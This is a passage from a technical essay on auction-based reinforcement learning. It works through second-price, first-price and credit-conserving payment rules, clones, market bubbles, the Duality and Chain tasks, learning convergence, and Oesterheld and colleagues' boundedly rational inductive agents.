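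Bidding alike doesn't help in states that the system never visits. Suppose all the clones in the two-step task bid 0 in Y. Y then sells for nothing, so the clones of B bid 0 at the start, those of A win with 6.6, and the system always goes to X. The bids in Y are far too low, but they cost nobody anything because Y never comes up for sale. Game theorists exclude this by requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which Feldman and colleagues define as one where the bids form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur. Chang and colleagues achieve much the same in theory by defining each agent's profit separately in every state. But a learner gets evidence only from the states it enters, so something has to make it try Y now and then.

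Gemp and colleagues raise a different objection to clones. With exact clones, the winner pays its full value and makes no profit, so an independent business would have no strict reason to take part, and no reason to copy its own agent and compete with itself. An engineer who builds all the agents can require both. But zero profit also weakens the accurate equilibrium. In the last row of the table, one of the clones worth 2 could lower its bid from 2 to 0 and lose nothing. Its twin would still win, now at a price of 1, and no competitor would be bidding the same value.

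## Can truthful bidding and conserved money hold at the same time?

The second-price rule conflicts with conservation of money, which Baum relied on to tie profit to reward. Chang and colleagues credit the seller with the highest bid but charge the buyer only the second-highest. In the two-step task, A bids 10 for state Y and B bids 6. A pays 6, but B, which produced Y, receives 10, so no agent pays the other 4.

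Paying B only 6 would conserve money, but B would then earn less than Y is worth. Y is worth 10 because A can earn 10 there, and B's bid at the start must reflect that value for the better plan to win on its merits.

The gaps add up over an episode. Let $b^{(1)}_t$ be the highest bid in auction *t* and $b^{(2)}_t$ the second-highest. Without discounting, the winners' profits over *n* auctions sum to

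$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \;-\; b^{(2)}_1 \;+\; \sum_{t=2}^{n}\left(b^{(1)}_t - b^{(2)}_t\right).$$

The last sum is new money, which has no counterpart in the Hayek machine's accounts. Because of it, the agents' joint profit rises when the gap between the top two bids widens, even if the reward stays the same.

### How a bubble forms

Suppose that in state M, agent C can move to state N for no reward, while agent D can end the episode for a reward of 10. In N, agent E can end the episode for a reward of 1, and no other agent can earn anything. Rewards are not discounted, so N is worth 1 and D should win in M.

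Now let E bid 50 in N while the others bid 0. E wins, pays nothing and earns 1. C receives 50 for producing N, so C bids 50 in M, beats D and pays 10. The accounts look excellent:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 0 | 1 (reward) | 1 |

The two agents together make 41 from a reward of 1, and the system loses the 10 that D would have earned. This is a *market bubble*, a bid far above what the state is worth. It can last because the bidder doesn't pay the price that the seller receives.

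E makes a profit of 1 whether it bids 1 or 50, so its profit gives it no reason to correct the bid. C is bidding truthfully, given what N sells for. The right agent wins the auction with the overbidding, unlike in the wrong-winner equilibria, but the mistake happens one step earlier, in M.

If E had to pay its own bid, it would lose 49 and soon bid less. If C received only what E pays, C would get nothing for N and would leave M to D. Either change conserves money and ends this bubble, but each has its own drawback.

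Chang and colleagues' agents don't need wealth to survive as Baum's do, so the created money can't keep a useless agent solvent. Instead, it distorts what agents learn, because an agent's income is its only evidence of its action's value. In a market of separate businesses, somebody would also have to supply the money. Gemp and colleagues point out that the platform running the auctions would have to subsidize the difference between the top two bids, which has no upper limit in theory.

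### Three ways to pay

Chang and colleagues compare three payment rules. In each of them the highest bidder wins, and only the payments differ:

| Rule | Winner's profit | What it gives up without clones |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade (first-price) | $r_t + \gamma b^{(1)}_{t+1} - b^{(1)}_t$ | Truthful bidding |
| Vickrey (second-price) | $r_t + \gamma b^{(1)}_{t+1} - b^{(2)}_t$ | Conservation of money |
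| Credit-conserving Vickrey | $r_t + \gamma b^{(2)}_{t+1} - b^{(2)}_t$ | Agreement with the Bellman equation |

Under the bucket brigade, the seller receives what the buyer pays, and truthful bids would satisfy the Bellman equation. But if A expects B to bid no more than 6 for Y, A will lower its own bid from its true value to slightly above 6, and Y will sell for about 6. Qi and colleagues use this rule with fixed bids, so their agents can't lower them.

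Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the seller the second-highest bid. Bidders still lose nothing by bidding truthfully within each auction, but a state now sells for the value the runner-up expects to get from it, while the Bellman equation requires the value of the best action.

In the two-step task, the rule happens to do no harm. Y sells for 6 and X for 2, so winning at the start is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to B and 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 to A, and B still wins. If B could earn only 4 in Y, the best plan would stay the same, because A acts there. But Y would now sell for 4, B's value at the start would drop to 3.6, and A would win. The system would then earn a return of 6.6 instead of 9.

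The error compounds over a long chain. If the runner-up's action is always worth 80 per cent of the best one, each sale passes back only 80 per cent of the value, which acts as a second discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten sales ahead should be worth 0.35, but under the credit-conserving rule it is worth less than 0.04.

Gemp and colleagues reject the credit-conserving rule because they think it passes back too little, and they prefer first-price auctions. The advantage is unclear because bidders in a first-price auction shade their bids, offering less than their true values. In Vickrey's case of three bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 20, the highest value averages 15. If bidders offer two thirds of their values, the average price is 10. The second-highest value, which the credit-conserving rule passes back, also averages 10, so both rules pass back the same amount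 on average. First-price auctions would pass back more only if the agents shaded their bids less than this, for instance because they hadn't yet learned how low they could bid.

The credit-conserving rule removes one source of false profit. Under the plain Vickrey rule, an agent that looked ahead could sell a state to itself at an absurdly high price while paying only its rival's bid. With conserved payments, it would receive exactly what it paid. It could still push up the price by bidding just under the expected winner, say 9.90 for Y against A's 10. Chang and colleagues' short-sighted agents have no incentive to do so.

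### Duality: a good state with only one buyer

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* includes a small task, Duality, in which the lack of a second buyer leads the system to the wrong behaviour. It has two useful states, which can be numbered 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right:

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leads to a dead end with negative rewards | Earns 0.5, leads to 1 |
| 1 | Earns 0.5, leads to 0 | Earns 0.3, stays in 1 |

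The best policy alternates between the two states and earns 0.5 a step. Staying in state 1 earns 0.3 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and staying in state 1 forever is worth 3.

Suppose there is one agent for each action and the auctions use the credit-conserving rule. In state 0, the left agent's action is harmful, so it bids 0. The right agent wins whatever it bids and pays 0, and the agent that produced state 0 receives 0. This determines what happens in state 1:

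- Moving left earns 0.5 and produces a state that sells for nothing, so winning is worth 0.5 to the left agent.
- Moving right earns 0.3 and keeps the system in state 1, which sells for the left agent's bid of 0.5. Winning is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the right agent.

The right agent outbids the left agent, pays 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. The same auction then repeats with the same result, so the system stays in the loop worth 0.3 a step. Both agents bid truthfully. The left agent could take the system to a state worth 5, but it can't charge for that state because only one agent would bid for it.

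The loop doesn't depend on a carefully chosen discount factor, because winning in state 1 is worth more to the right agent whenever 0.3 + 0.5γ is greater than 0.5, which is true for any γ above 0.4. First-price auctions lead to the same loop if the right agent realises that it has no rival in state 0 and bids next to nothing there.

Under the plain Vickrey rule, the right agent can bid 5 in state 0 and still pay 0, while the left agent receives the full 5 for producing that state. Winning in state 1 is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 to the left agent and 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8 to the right agent, so the left agent wins and the system alternates as it should. However, each round trip creates 5 in new money in state 0 and another 0.2 in state 1, but earns only 1 in reward.

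### Two buyers with the same action

Truthful bidding and conserved money can hold at the same time if each agent has a clone. If two agents can move right in state 0 and both bid 5, the winner pays 5 and the seller receives 5, so no money is created, and the price equals the value given by the Bellman equation. In state 1, two left agents bid 5 and the right agents bid 4.8, so the price is again 5. When the top two bids are equal, the three profit formulas are identical.

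Clones also remove the incentive to shade bids under the bucket brigade, because an agent whose clone bids 5 can't win with a lower bid. This makes truthful bidding an equilibrium, though not a dominant strategy.

All of this holds only at the truthful equilibrium, when both clones bid exactly what winning is worth. The follow-up paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, implements the pair as a single agent that bids twice from the same parameters. Even then, a gap usually remains between the two bids because they are drawn at random, and an agent needs some randomness to learn which bids are profitable.

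Suppose both clones bid uniformly at random between 4 and 6 for a state worth 5. The higher bid averages 5.33 and the lower one 4.67.

| Rule | Buyer pays, on average | Seller receives, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Vickrey | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The plain Vickrey rule now creates 0.67 of new money per sale, or almost 13 in an episode of 20 auctions, 19 of which are sales by one agent to the next. It also rewards idle agents. An agent that buys this state for 4.67, changes nothing and resells it receives 5.33, which is worth 4.80 after a 10 per cent discount. The agent gains 0.13, and so does the next buyer if it is also idle.

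Neither conserving rule makes idling profitable in this example, because the average resale price equals the average purchase price and discounting turns the trade into a loss. Both still misprice the state by 0.33, in opposite directions. For evenly spread bids, the gap between the two draws averages a third of the range, so it shrinks as the agents become more certain and the range narrows. The distortion is therefore largest early in training, when the agents are least certain what their actions are worth.

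### Chain: how far back the reward travels

The Chain task in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* tests whether sales can carry the value of a distant reward back to the start. The states form a row, and the only reward, 0.8, is at the far end. Each episode stops after 20 steps in case the agents keep passing the state back and forth without reaching the goal.

The payment rules imply very different bids here. Take a start that is five moves from the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and one agent for each direction, and leave aside the deadline. These are the forward agent's equilibrium bids:

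| Moves left to the goal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids with clones, any of the three rules | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey, no clones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bucket brigade, no clones, well-informed bidders | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The zeros arise because the prices of two neighbouring states limit each other. One move from the goal, the forward agent is willing to pay 0.80, but under the credit-conserving rule it pays only the backward agent's bid. The backward agent would return the system to the previous state, so it bids 90 per cent of that state's price. That price can't exceed 90 per cent of the price one move from the goal, because no agent moving forward would pay more. The price one move from the goal is therefore at most 81 per cent of itself, so it must be zero. A starting price of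 0.50 would drop to 0.41 or less, then to 0.33 or less, and so on.

Early agents then have no financial reason to move forward. The forward agent near the goal bids 0.80, but the agent that brought the system there receives nothing. In the first-price version, the same forward agent has no serious competitor either, so it lowers its bid until it passes nothing back.

The plain Vickrey rule is compatible with truthful bids even without clones, since the seller receives the forward agent's full bid of 0.80. But the rule doesn't correct a bid that drifts. Next to the goal, the backward agent truthfully bids 0.65, so the forward agent pays 0.65 whether it bids 0.80 or 8. If its bid drifts up to 8, the agent that acted in the previous state receives 8, and the error spreads towards the start. Clones that bid the same amount stop this drift.

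Chang and colleagues used the credit-conserving rule with clones when they tested how well a trained system adapts to a new goal. The combination makes sense for learners with noisy bids, because the clone keeps prices close to the value of the best action and money is conserved even when an agent and its clone bid differently. The remaining error makes every extra sale slightly unprofitable, which pushes the system towards shorter routes. This could be harmful in some tasks, such as those where the better route is longer.

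### Competitors that are almost clones

Gemp and colleagues tested the three payment rules without clones in a simulated translation market. Each agent translates between one pair of languages at its own cost, and a task pays $1 when the text reaches the target language. Translating French directly into English costs $0.50, while going through Spanish costs $0.02. The agents must find the cheaper route by buying and reselling partly translated texts.

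With one agent per language pair, many texts had only one useful buyer, as state 0 does in Duality. Under the plain second-price rule, such a buyer bid truthfully but paid nothing. The platform had to add $0.88 for a text in Spanish, almost as much as the final reward. Under the credit-conserving rule, the buyer paid nothing and the seller received nothing. Under the first-price rule, the buyer learned to bid almost nothing.

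The two conserving markets then collapsed from the end of the chain towards the beginning. Agents that supplied a sole buyer couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. Their exit left other texts with a single buyer, whose bids dropped in turn. Every translation costs money, so a seller without income can't continue. This makes the collapse more severe than in Duality, where the system still earns 0.3 a step.

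Adding competitors with different costs, each within 50 per cent of the base cost for its language pair, solved the problem without exact copies. The agents found the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04 with no subsidy. With two competitors per pair, the result depended on how the agents learned to shade their first-price bids. One method drew each bid at random around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so even with a perfect estimate the best agent lost half of its auctions, which was often enough to break the chain. With four competitors per pair, all the methods worked. The evidence comes from one small artificial task with three runs per setting, but the failures match the predictions of the payment formulas.

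*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that near-copies can be enough. In the first-price auctions it analyses, AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. If several bidders usually value a prompt at some minimum share of the best achievable result or more, competition among them limits the loss from strategic bidding, and the loss shrinks to zero as that share rises. Trivedi and colleagues expect real markets to meet this condition because developers often distil the best models into cheaper ones that perform almost as well.

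That result concerns who wins a prompt, but in an auction economy the price must also carry value back through a series of resales. Small differences between agents matter more there because they compound. If the second-best agent's value is always 95 per cent of the best agent's, and each state sells for the second-best agent's value, five sales pass back 77 per cent of the final reward before discounting, and twenty pass back only 36 per cent.

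## Do agents that must learn their bids find the best joint policy?

The accurate bids in the examples so far came from solving equations. A learner has to find them by trial and error, starting from random bids, and a proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that learning will reach it. Chang and colleagues therefore trained bidders on a series of small tasks and compared their bids with the true values.

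### How a bidder learns

Each agent has a neural network that reads the current state and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The agent draws its bid at random from this distribution. Chang and colleagues scale the rewards so that returns fit in the same range. The random draws make the agent explore, because an agent that usually bids 0.4 will sometimes bid 0.5 and record the result.

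Chang and colleagues train the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO collects a batch of experience, compares each result with a prediction from a second network, and makes choices whose results beat the prediction more likely. It also keeps each update small so that a few lucky results can't overturn the policy. With their setting, the training objective stops rewarding a change once the probability of a choice has moved by 20 per cent.

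PPO normally trains a single policy to increase the return, but here every bidder runs PPO on its own auction profit. Suppose an agent's action earns 0.60 and ends the episode. The agent bids 0.70, its clone bids 0.65 and everyone else bids less. The agent wins, pays 0.65 and loses 0.05, while the clone makes a profit of zero. If the agent's network had predicted a profit of zero, PPO makes bids near 0.70 less likely in that state.

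Each bid is a one-step problem, because the price in the next auction determines the profit. But that price depends on other agents, which are also learning. In the two-step task, B's best bid at the start rises from 1.8 to 9 as A's bid for Y rises from 2 to 10, although B's action and the rewards stay the same. B's rivals at the start are also changing their bids, which changes the price B pays. PPO limits this problem partly by learning only from recent experience, but the next round of updates will change even recent prices.

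### Four actions with known values

The simplest test has no resale. It has a single state and four actions, which earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a truthful bid equals the reward. Chang and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Number of agents | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 4 | Reward minus its own bid |
| Vickrey | 4 | Reward minus the second-highest bid |
| Cloned Vickrey | 8 | Reward minus the second-highest bid |
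| Reward only | 4 | Reward |

In each round, the program randomly picked how many agents would take part, from two up to all of them, and then which ones. If every agent had taken part in every round, the agent worth 0.8 would soon have won almost every time, and the others would have learned little about their own values.

The cloned Vickrey agents made the most accurate bids and earned the most reward. Under the reward-only rule, agents pay nothing for bidding high, so even the agent worth 0.2 profits from bidding as high as it can. First-price bidders have a reason to bid low because the winner pays its own bid.

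The payment rule made bids more spread out in the Vickrey version without clones. If the others bid truthfully, the agent worth 0.8 never pays more than 0.6, so every bid above 0.6 is equally profitable. The agent worth 0.2 has even less to learn from, because it always faces at least one rival with a higher value, so it never wins when the others bid truthfully.

A clone gives an agent a rival with exactly the same value, but not always often enough. With eight agents, the two clones worth 0.2 are the sole bidders in only about one round in 196.

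In Chain and Duality, where one agent's bid is another's income, the systems with clones learned better policies than those without. But in Chain, the agents in a cloned system under the plain Vickrey rule learned to bid more for moving back than for moving towards the goal. They didn't learn to bid truthfully, even though truthful bidding is an equilibrium of that system.

### Agents with ready-made skills

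An agent's action can be more than a single move. In the Mental Rotation task, each agent applies a fixed transformation to an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The program first rotates a digit by 60 degrees in either direction, then shifts it up, down, left or right by 29 per cent of the image's width. There are six kinds of agent, one for each rotation and each shift, and every agent has a clone. After two actions, a pretrained classifier reads the digit, and the system receives a reward of 1 if the classifier is right.

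Only one of the 36 possible pairs of actions reverses both changes exactly, and it undoes the shift before the rotation. The agents must recognise the correct action from the image alone. The system reached a mean return of 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so the classifier read about 93 per cent of the digits correctly. This was the most varied task in the paper, with 60,000 digits in eight arrangements each, or 480,000 images (the paper's figure of 240,000 seems to be a slip). Chang and colleagues give no result on this task for the usual approach, a single policy, so the experiment shows that the auctions can work with images but not that they work better.

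The Two Rooms task does include such a comparison. A red door separates two rooms, and the second room contains a green square and a blue square. Chang and colleagues first trained separate skills for going through the door, reaching the green square and reaching the blue square, then kept those skills fixed and trained only the choice between them. Only the green square earned a reward during this training, after which they switched the reward to the blue square.

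The economy learned the first task faster than a single PPO policy that chose among the same three skills, and it adapted much faster after the switch. A third learner, which chose individual moves without the skills, never solved the first task.

After the switch, the blue agent has to start outbidding the green agent, while the door agent should carry on as before. More of the single policy's parameters changed during retraining, and by larger amounts. Chang and colleagues suspect that the single policy adapts slowly because a change to one choice disturbs the others. In their plain-language account, they call the evidence "suggestive".

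The economy doesn't fully protect the door agent either. When the green agent learns that its square no longer pays, it bids less for the second room, so the door agent's income drops until the blue agent learns to bid. Until then, the door agent keeps its place only if no rival outbids it.

### Changing one decision and keeping the rest

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, the 2021 follow-up, turns this explanation into a definition. It starts with the example of a restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burrito. If the meat makes customers ill, only the second cook should change what they do.

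A learner computes a feedback signal δ for each decision in an episode. Credit assignment is *modular* if these signals have no information in common once the record of the episode, *x*, and the current decision rules, *f*, are known:

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0 \quad \text{(up to a constant)}.$$

*I* is the number of bits saved by describing the signals together instead of separately, using the shortest possible programs. No general procedure can compute *I*, so the paper replaces it with a check on how the algorithm works. The algorithm fails this check if some hidden intermediate quantity feeds into the signals for more than one decision. For the learner as a whole to be modular, the rules for different actions must also have separate parameters.

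| Method | Quantity shared between signals | Modular credit assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO | The total that makes the action probabilities add up to 1 | No |
| Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead | A sum of estimated returns over several steps | No |
| One-step temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning and the cloned Vickrey auction | None, unless the episode contains a cycle | Yes, without cycles |

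As an example of the first row, suppose a policy chooses action C with probability 0.9 and two other actions with probability 0.05 each. If a failure lowers C's probability to 0.5, the other two must rise to a total of 0.5, whether or not they are good actions. In an auction, C's bid can drop from 0.8 to 0.3 while the other bids stay the same. The bidders also train with PPO, but each applies it to its own bid, so the bids don't have to add up to a fixed total.

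If an episode enters the same state twice, the price of that state affects the feedback for two decisions. The paper treats such cycles as special cases and leaves them out, but the best policy in Duality is a cycle between two states.

The definition also doesn't require an auction. Q-learning with a table satisfies it, and so does Q-learning with neural networks if each action has its own network. The paper describes the cloned Vickrey auction as the only known method with separate networks, but notes that others would be easy to build.

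The experiments tested the idea on tasks in which the learner passes through a series of rooms. Each room contains the key to one door. The right door leads to the next room, and any other choice leaves the learner where it is. The only reward comes at the end. After learning a sequence such as A, B, C, the learner faces a new task in which one decision has changed, for example A, B, D. The experiments covered three arrangements of decisions with three changes each, making nine transfer tasks.

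The experiments compared the economy with ordinary PPO and a version of PPO with a separate network for each action. All three learned the original tasks at similar speeds, but the economy adapted with the fewest samples in all nine transfers. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions changed. In that case, ordinary PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as the economy, and PPO with separate networks needed 6.1 times as many. The version with separate networks unlearned the first two decisions, which were still correct, and had to relearn them.

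Running the auctions doubled the time for 10 million samples from three hours to six. The largest advantages therefore shrink to about sevenfold and threefold when measured in time.

In another experiment, the learners trained on one task, then on a second that needed different actions, and then on the first again. The economy recovered the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks matched the economy. Here, separate networks seem to have prevented forgetting, with or without modular credit assignment.

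These results are more reliable than the earlier ones because they come from ten runs per setting. Chang and colleagues had used three runs for the four-action test, Mental Rotation and Two Rooms, and five for Chain and Duality. But the tasks involve only two or three decisions, and the experiments don't include a one-step method with separate networks and no auction, which would satisfy the definition equally well. The results therefore support modular credit assignment but can't show that buying and selling adds anything.

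No larger test of the same design followed. Chang's web page *Ph.D. Research*, which lists selected publications up to 2023, includes no auction paper after this one. In Qi and colleagues' system, agents pay their own bids, so it doesn't test the second-price rule.

### Does learning settle on truthful bids?

Chang and colleagues describe the learning dynamics of such systems as an open problem. PPO, a policy-gradient method, adjusts a policy in whatever direction currently seems to improve its results. When several learners do this at once, each adjustment changes what is best for the others, and their policies can cycle without settling. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar (2019) constructed games in which learners do not converge to the Nash equilibrium even when they start close to it.

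More favourable results need extra conditions. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* that learners that start near a stable equilibrium will probably reach it. Roughly, an equilibrium is stable if any small departure creates a pull back towards it. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction isn't stable, because a bidder can usually change its bid slightly without affecting its profit. Exact clones don't make it stable, since at the truthful equilibrium each makes zero profit whether it wins or loses. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) found no convergence guarantee that directly applied to multi-stage auctions with continuous bids.

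Researchers know more about single auctions that repeat many times. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied two bidders that gradually favour the bids that would have earned most in the past. In their second-price example, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The higher-value bidder soon wins every time, but neither learns to bid truthfully. The winner's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's between 0 and 0.5, because a bidder with no chance of winning has no reason to correct its bid. According to *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), whether the loser becomes truthful depends on how fast it learns relative to the winner.

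In a one-off sale, this only lowers the average price, from 0.5 to about 0.27. In an auction economy, the agent that produced the state would also be paid too little because of the wrong bids. The state is worth 1, but that agent would receive an average of 0.75 under the plain Vickrey rule and 0.27 under the credit-conserving one. Although the right agent would win this auction, the misleading payment could let the wrong agent win the one before it.

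Varied competition can prevent this. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that a broad class of learners very probably becomes truthful in second-price auctions if bidders get new values every round and bid at random for an initial period. Every possible value has some chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals, so every wrong bid eventually costs money. Leaving out agents at random in the four-action test has a similar but smaller effect. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no such variation built in, because an action's value in a given state stays the same once the later bids have settled.

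Competitors with equal values can also help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders that, much like clones, both valued an item at 1. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid the highest amount available below 1. In first-price auctions, where a winner gains by only just beating its rival, their bids fell to an average of 0.24. The comparison isn't exact, because these bidders took future auctions into account, unlike the short-sighted agents of Chang and colleagues, but it suggests that clones also need the second-price rule to learn to bid close to their values.

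First-price auctions can work if bidders get better information. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bids became competitive when bidders learned after each auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, proved a related result for bidders that know how changing any of their bids would affect their profit. The price, averaged over time, is at most two bid steps below the second-highest value. When two clones share the highest value, that is close to what the item is worth. The losing agents in Chang and colleagues' experiments record only a profit of zero, so they have much less information.

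*Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) studies bidders that adjust their bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. It shows that the bids settle on a unique equilibrium if enough competitors bid similar amounts for each type of item. A large total number of bidders is not enough. The agents of Chang and colleagues have no budgets, but their clones similarly provide competitors with close bids.

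None of these single-auction results covers a chain of resales, but they suggest how learning could succeed in a task with a fixed last step. Bids could settle backward from the last auction, in the same order as in the deletion argument. For this to produce the best policy, the bids at each step must become accurate as well as steady. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, bids become steady on average but not accurate. If this happened at one step in a chain, every earlier agent would learn from the wrong price.

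## What can be guaranteed when the bidders are not assumed to be rational?

A guarantee based on equilibrium helps only if the bidders reach the equilibrium, and learning bidders may not. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) allows any program to bid, without assuming that bidders respond sensibly to one another or even try to make a profit. Its guarantees come from an auction in which programs that overpromise run out of money. Baum expected irrational agents to go broke in the Hayek machine, and this theory proves something similar, but only for single decisions.

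Oesterheld and colleagues call the whole learner a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, and its bidding agents *hypotheses*. In each round, the BRIA picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't learn what reward the other options would have given. It tries to maximize the current round's reward, regardless of how its choice affects later rounds. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it, and the BRIA makes its own estimate of the reward it will receive.

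### Two requirements

A BRIA must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round *t* and $r_t$ is the reward it receives, the average overestimate after *T* rounds is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t).$$

As *T* grows, this average must eventually stay below any given positive number. The requirement is easy to meet on its own, because a learner that always estimated 0 would satisfy it regardless of its choices.

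The other requirement, *coverage*, stops the BRIA from ignoring good advice. Let $h_t$ be the reward that a hypothesis promises in round *t*. The BRIA *rejects* the hypothesis in that round if $h_t > e_t$, meaning that the promise exceeds the BRIA's own estimate. It may keep doing so forever only if it also keeps testing the hypothesis by choosing what it recommends, and the tests go badly. If *M* is the set of test rounds, the record of the hypothesis after *T* rounds is

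$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - h_t).$$

Either the rejections stop after a finite number of rounds, or the record measured at those rejections falls towards minus infinity. A learner could also meet this requirement, taken alone, by always estimating 1, since no promise can be higher.

The two requirements together force good choices. Suppose each round offers a choice between a known amount *x* and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. The digit is too hard to compute in time, so the bet is worth 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises *x* always earns what it promises, and one that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns more than it promises on average. The BRIA can therefore reject each of them only finitely often, so its estimate must settle at or above the larger of *x* and 0.49, and its average reward must match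 that estimate. The same argument applies to promises ever closer to 0.5, so the BRIA must almost always take the bet when *x* is below 0.5 and the known amount when *x* is above it.

Comparing hypotheses by their average rewards, without promises, could rank a worse hypothesis above a better one. Suppose half the rounds offer a choice of 0.2 or 0.3, and the other half a choice of 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always takes the larger amount. Another takes the smallest amount above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the larger amount. If the learner tests the first only in low-reward rounds and the second only in high-reward rounds, their averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis can promise 0.9 in a high-reward round, outbid the second and deliver that reward.

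### An auction that builds such a learner

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA exists by constructing one. Each round has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder wins. The BRIA takes the option it recommends and adopts its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance of new money.

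A hypothesis that pays 0.6 and earns 0.6 breaks even, while one that pays 0.9 and earns 0.2 loses 0.7. Hypotheses can't go into debt, because they can't bid more than they have. The auction is first-price, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that a second-price auction would work equally well. The payment rule matters less here than in Chang and colleagues' design because the proof doesn't depend on the hypotheses' incentives.

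The allowances give hypotheses that have lost their money another chance. Without them, a good hypothesis that had bad luck early on could never bid again. Selection by wealth alone can be harsh. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) relates traders' wealth in asset markets to their regret, the amount by which they fall short of the best strategy in hindsight. If one trader's total regret exceeds another's by an ever-growing amount, its share of the wealth shrinks to zero, even if its average regret per round also shrinks to zero.

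Testing newcomers does much less harm in a prediction market, where traders bet on whether statements are true. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that if traders use a standard betting rule, the market's forecast is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If a newcomer with 1 per cent of the wealth puts the probability of a statement at 90 per cent and everyone else puts it at 40 per cent, the forecast rises only to 40.5 per cent. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld pointed out that advice about decisions can't be tested with so little harm, because the learner has to follow the advice to find out whether it is good.

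### An honest and a boastful hypothesis

Suppose every round offers the same two options, paying 0.6 and 0.2. One hypothesis recommends the first option and correctly estimates its reward at 0.6, while another recommends the second and overestimates its reward at 0.9. Both start with wealth of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.1/*t* in round *t*.

| Round | Boastful hypothesis's wealth | Its bid | Honest bid | Winner | Reward |
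|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.600 | Boastful | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 | Honest | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.600 | Honest | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.600 | Honest | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.600 | Boastful | 0.2 |
| 13 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.600 | Honest | 0.6 |

The boastful hypothesis loses most of its money in the first round. It saves its allowances until it can barely outbid the honest one in round 12, and loses its money again. Because the allowances keep shrinking, its next win comes in round 629 and the one after that around round 34,300. It never stops winning, but the share of rounds it wins goes to zero.

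Both requirements hold. Each test lowers the boastful hypothesis's record by 0.7, so the record falls without limit. The BRIA overestimates its reward by 0.7 in round 1 and by about 0.4 in round 12. These overestimates average less than 0.002 per round over the first 628 rounds.

### Why slow new money does no lasting harm

Baum and Durdanovic's agents stopped cooperating on the task whenever free money entered the Hayek machine, where it could end up with agents that sold to reckless bidders. The BRIA depends on free money, and one reason it can do so is that its hypotheses don't sell anything. The winning bid leaves the economy, as the first bid of each instance does in the Hayek machine, so a hypothesis can waste its own allowance but can't collect another's.

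The other reason is an accounting limit. Apart from the allowances, total wealth changes in each round only by the reward minus the winning bid, which is the overestimate with its sign reversed. Adding up all the rounds gives

total overestimate = money handed out − wealth that remains.

Wealth is never negative, so the total overestimate can't exceed the money handed out. In the example, the two hypotheses receive about 3.40 over the first 628 rounds, including their initial wealth, and still hold 2.30. The difference of 1.10 is the sum of the overestimates in rounds 1 and 12.

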